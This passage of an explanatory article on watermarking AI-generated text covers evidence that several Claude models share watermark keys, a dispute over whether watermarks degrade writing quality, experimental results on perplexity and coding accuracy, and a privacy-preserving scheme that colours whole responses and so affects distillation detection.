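The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence. It received the same prompts in both months and refused none of them, yet by November it had developed a pattern much like Fable's, with a correlation of 0.86. The result for Haiku 4.5 remains unexplained. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is now the most likely explanation for Fable's pattern, but that only Anthropic's detector could confirm that one is present.

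The similar patterns also suggest that several Claude models share the same keys. In that case, a test on Bob's model couldn't show which one wrote the text he used, and stray text from all of them would reinforce the same preferences. The method might also let customers partly check Anthropic's privacy statement. If two customers ran it on the same model and got clearly different patterns, they would have reason to suspect separate keys.

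### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

The announcement of Claude's watermark led some customers to cancel their subscriptions. *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026) argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. For example, leaping at a chance is slightly different from jumping at an opportunity. Gruber wants the model to choose the best word every time. Gruber accepts compromises for speed and cost because they benefit the user, but objects to one made only to mark where the text came from.

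Anthropic had addressed this in an explanation published two days earlier. When several words would do, Claude already chooses among them at random, and the watermark only changes the source of the randomness. The company also says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and cites Google's ratings of Gemini's answers.

Anthropic has the better argument about a single answer. Gruber describes a green-list scheme that makes some words more likely, while SynthID-Text can leave the average probabilities unchanged. An unmarked model also samples its words, so it doesn't reliably choose the best one either. Gruber's objection is stronger across many answers, because one fixed key affects them all. Anthropic hasn't said which version of SynthID-Text it uses or how strong the watermark is, so outsiders can't measure this effect in Claude.

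Nemecek and colleagues tested the version that leaves the average unchanged. For each of 500 questions, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote one answer with the watermark, one without it using the same random seed, and one without it using a different seed. The watermark changed average perplexity by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed changed it by up to 1.5%. Another language model compared the answers and showed almost no preference, with watermarked answers winning 50.1% and 51.5% of the time when ties counted as half.

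They also tested 364 programming problems. Gemma solved 61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without it, but Llama fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, more than chance would explain. These results support Anthropic's claim about prose but don't rule out a small loss on code. The tests used smaller models than Claude and no human judges.

### Watermarks that protect individual users

Some users object to a watermark because it could expose their use of AI. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, argue that regulators often need to know only how much text in a collection is AI-generated. Their scheme lets regulators estimate this share while limiting what anyone can learn about a single text.

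The watermark gives each complete response one colour instead of colouring every token. The program writes a response and hashes it with the key to determine its colour. If the response is green, the user receives it. If it is red, the user receives it with probability e^(−ε), and otherwise the program starts again. The setting ε controls privacy, and the watermark changes the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^ε.

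With ε at 1, the program delivers 37% of the red responses it writes. If half of all possible responses are green, about 73% of the delivered ones will be. A green essay is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with the watermark as without it, which is very weak evidence against its author. But if 550 essays in a collection of 1,000 are green, the estimated share with the watermark is

(0.55 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50) = 22%

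with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In Han and Hashimoto's tests on web text with ε at 1, the typical error was about 4 points. With only 100 essays and ε at 2, it was about 11 points. The program had to write about 1.5 responses for each one it delivered at an ε of 1, which costs far more than marking tokens.

The privacy guarantee applies to each text separately. Someone who published 50 marked essays would have about 37 green ones on average, compared with 25 by chance. A count of 37 has a p-value below 0.001.

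The scheme would also make distillation almost impossible to detect. A response's colour depends on the whole response instead of on short windows that recur in new text, so a student's new responses would be green no more often than chance, however many marked responses it had trained on.
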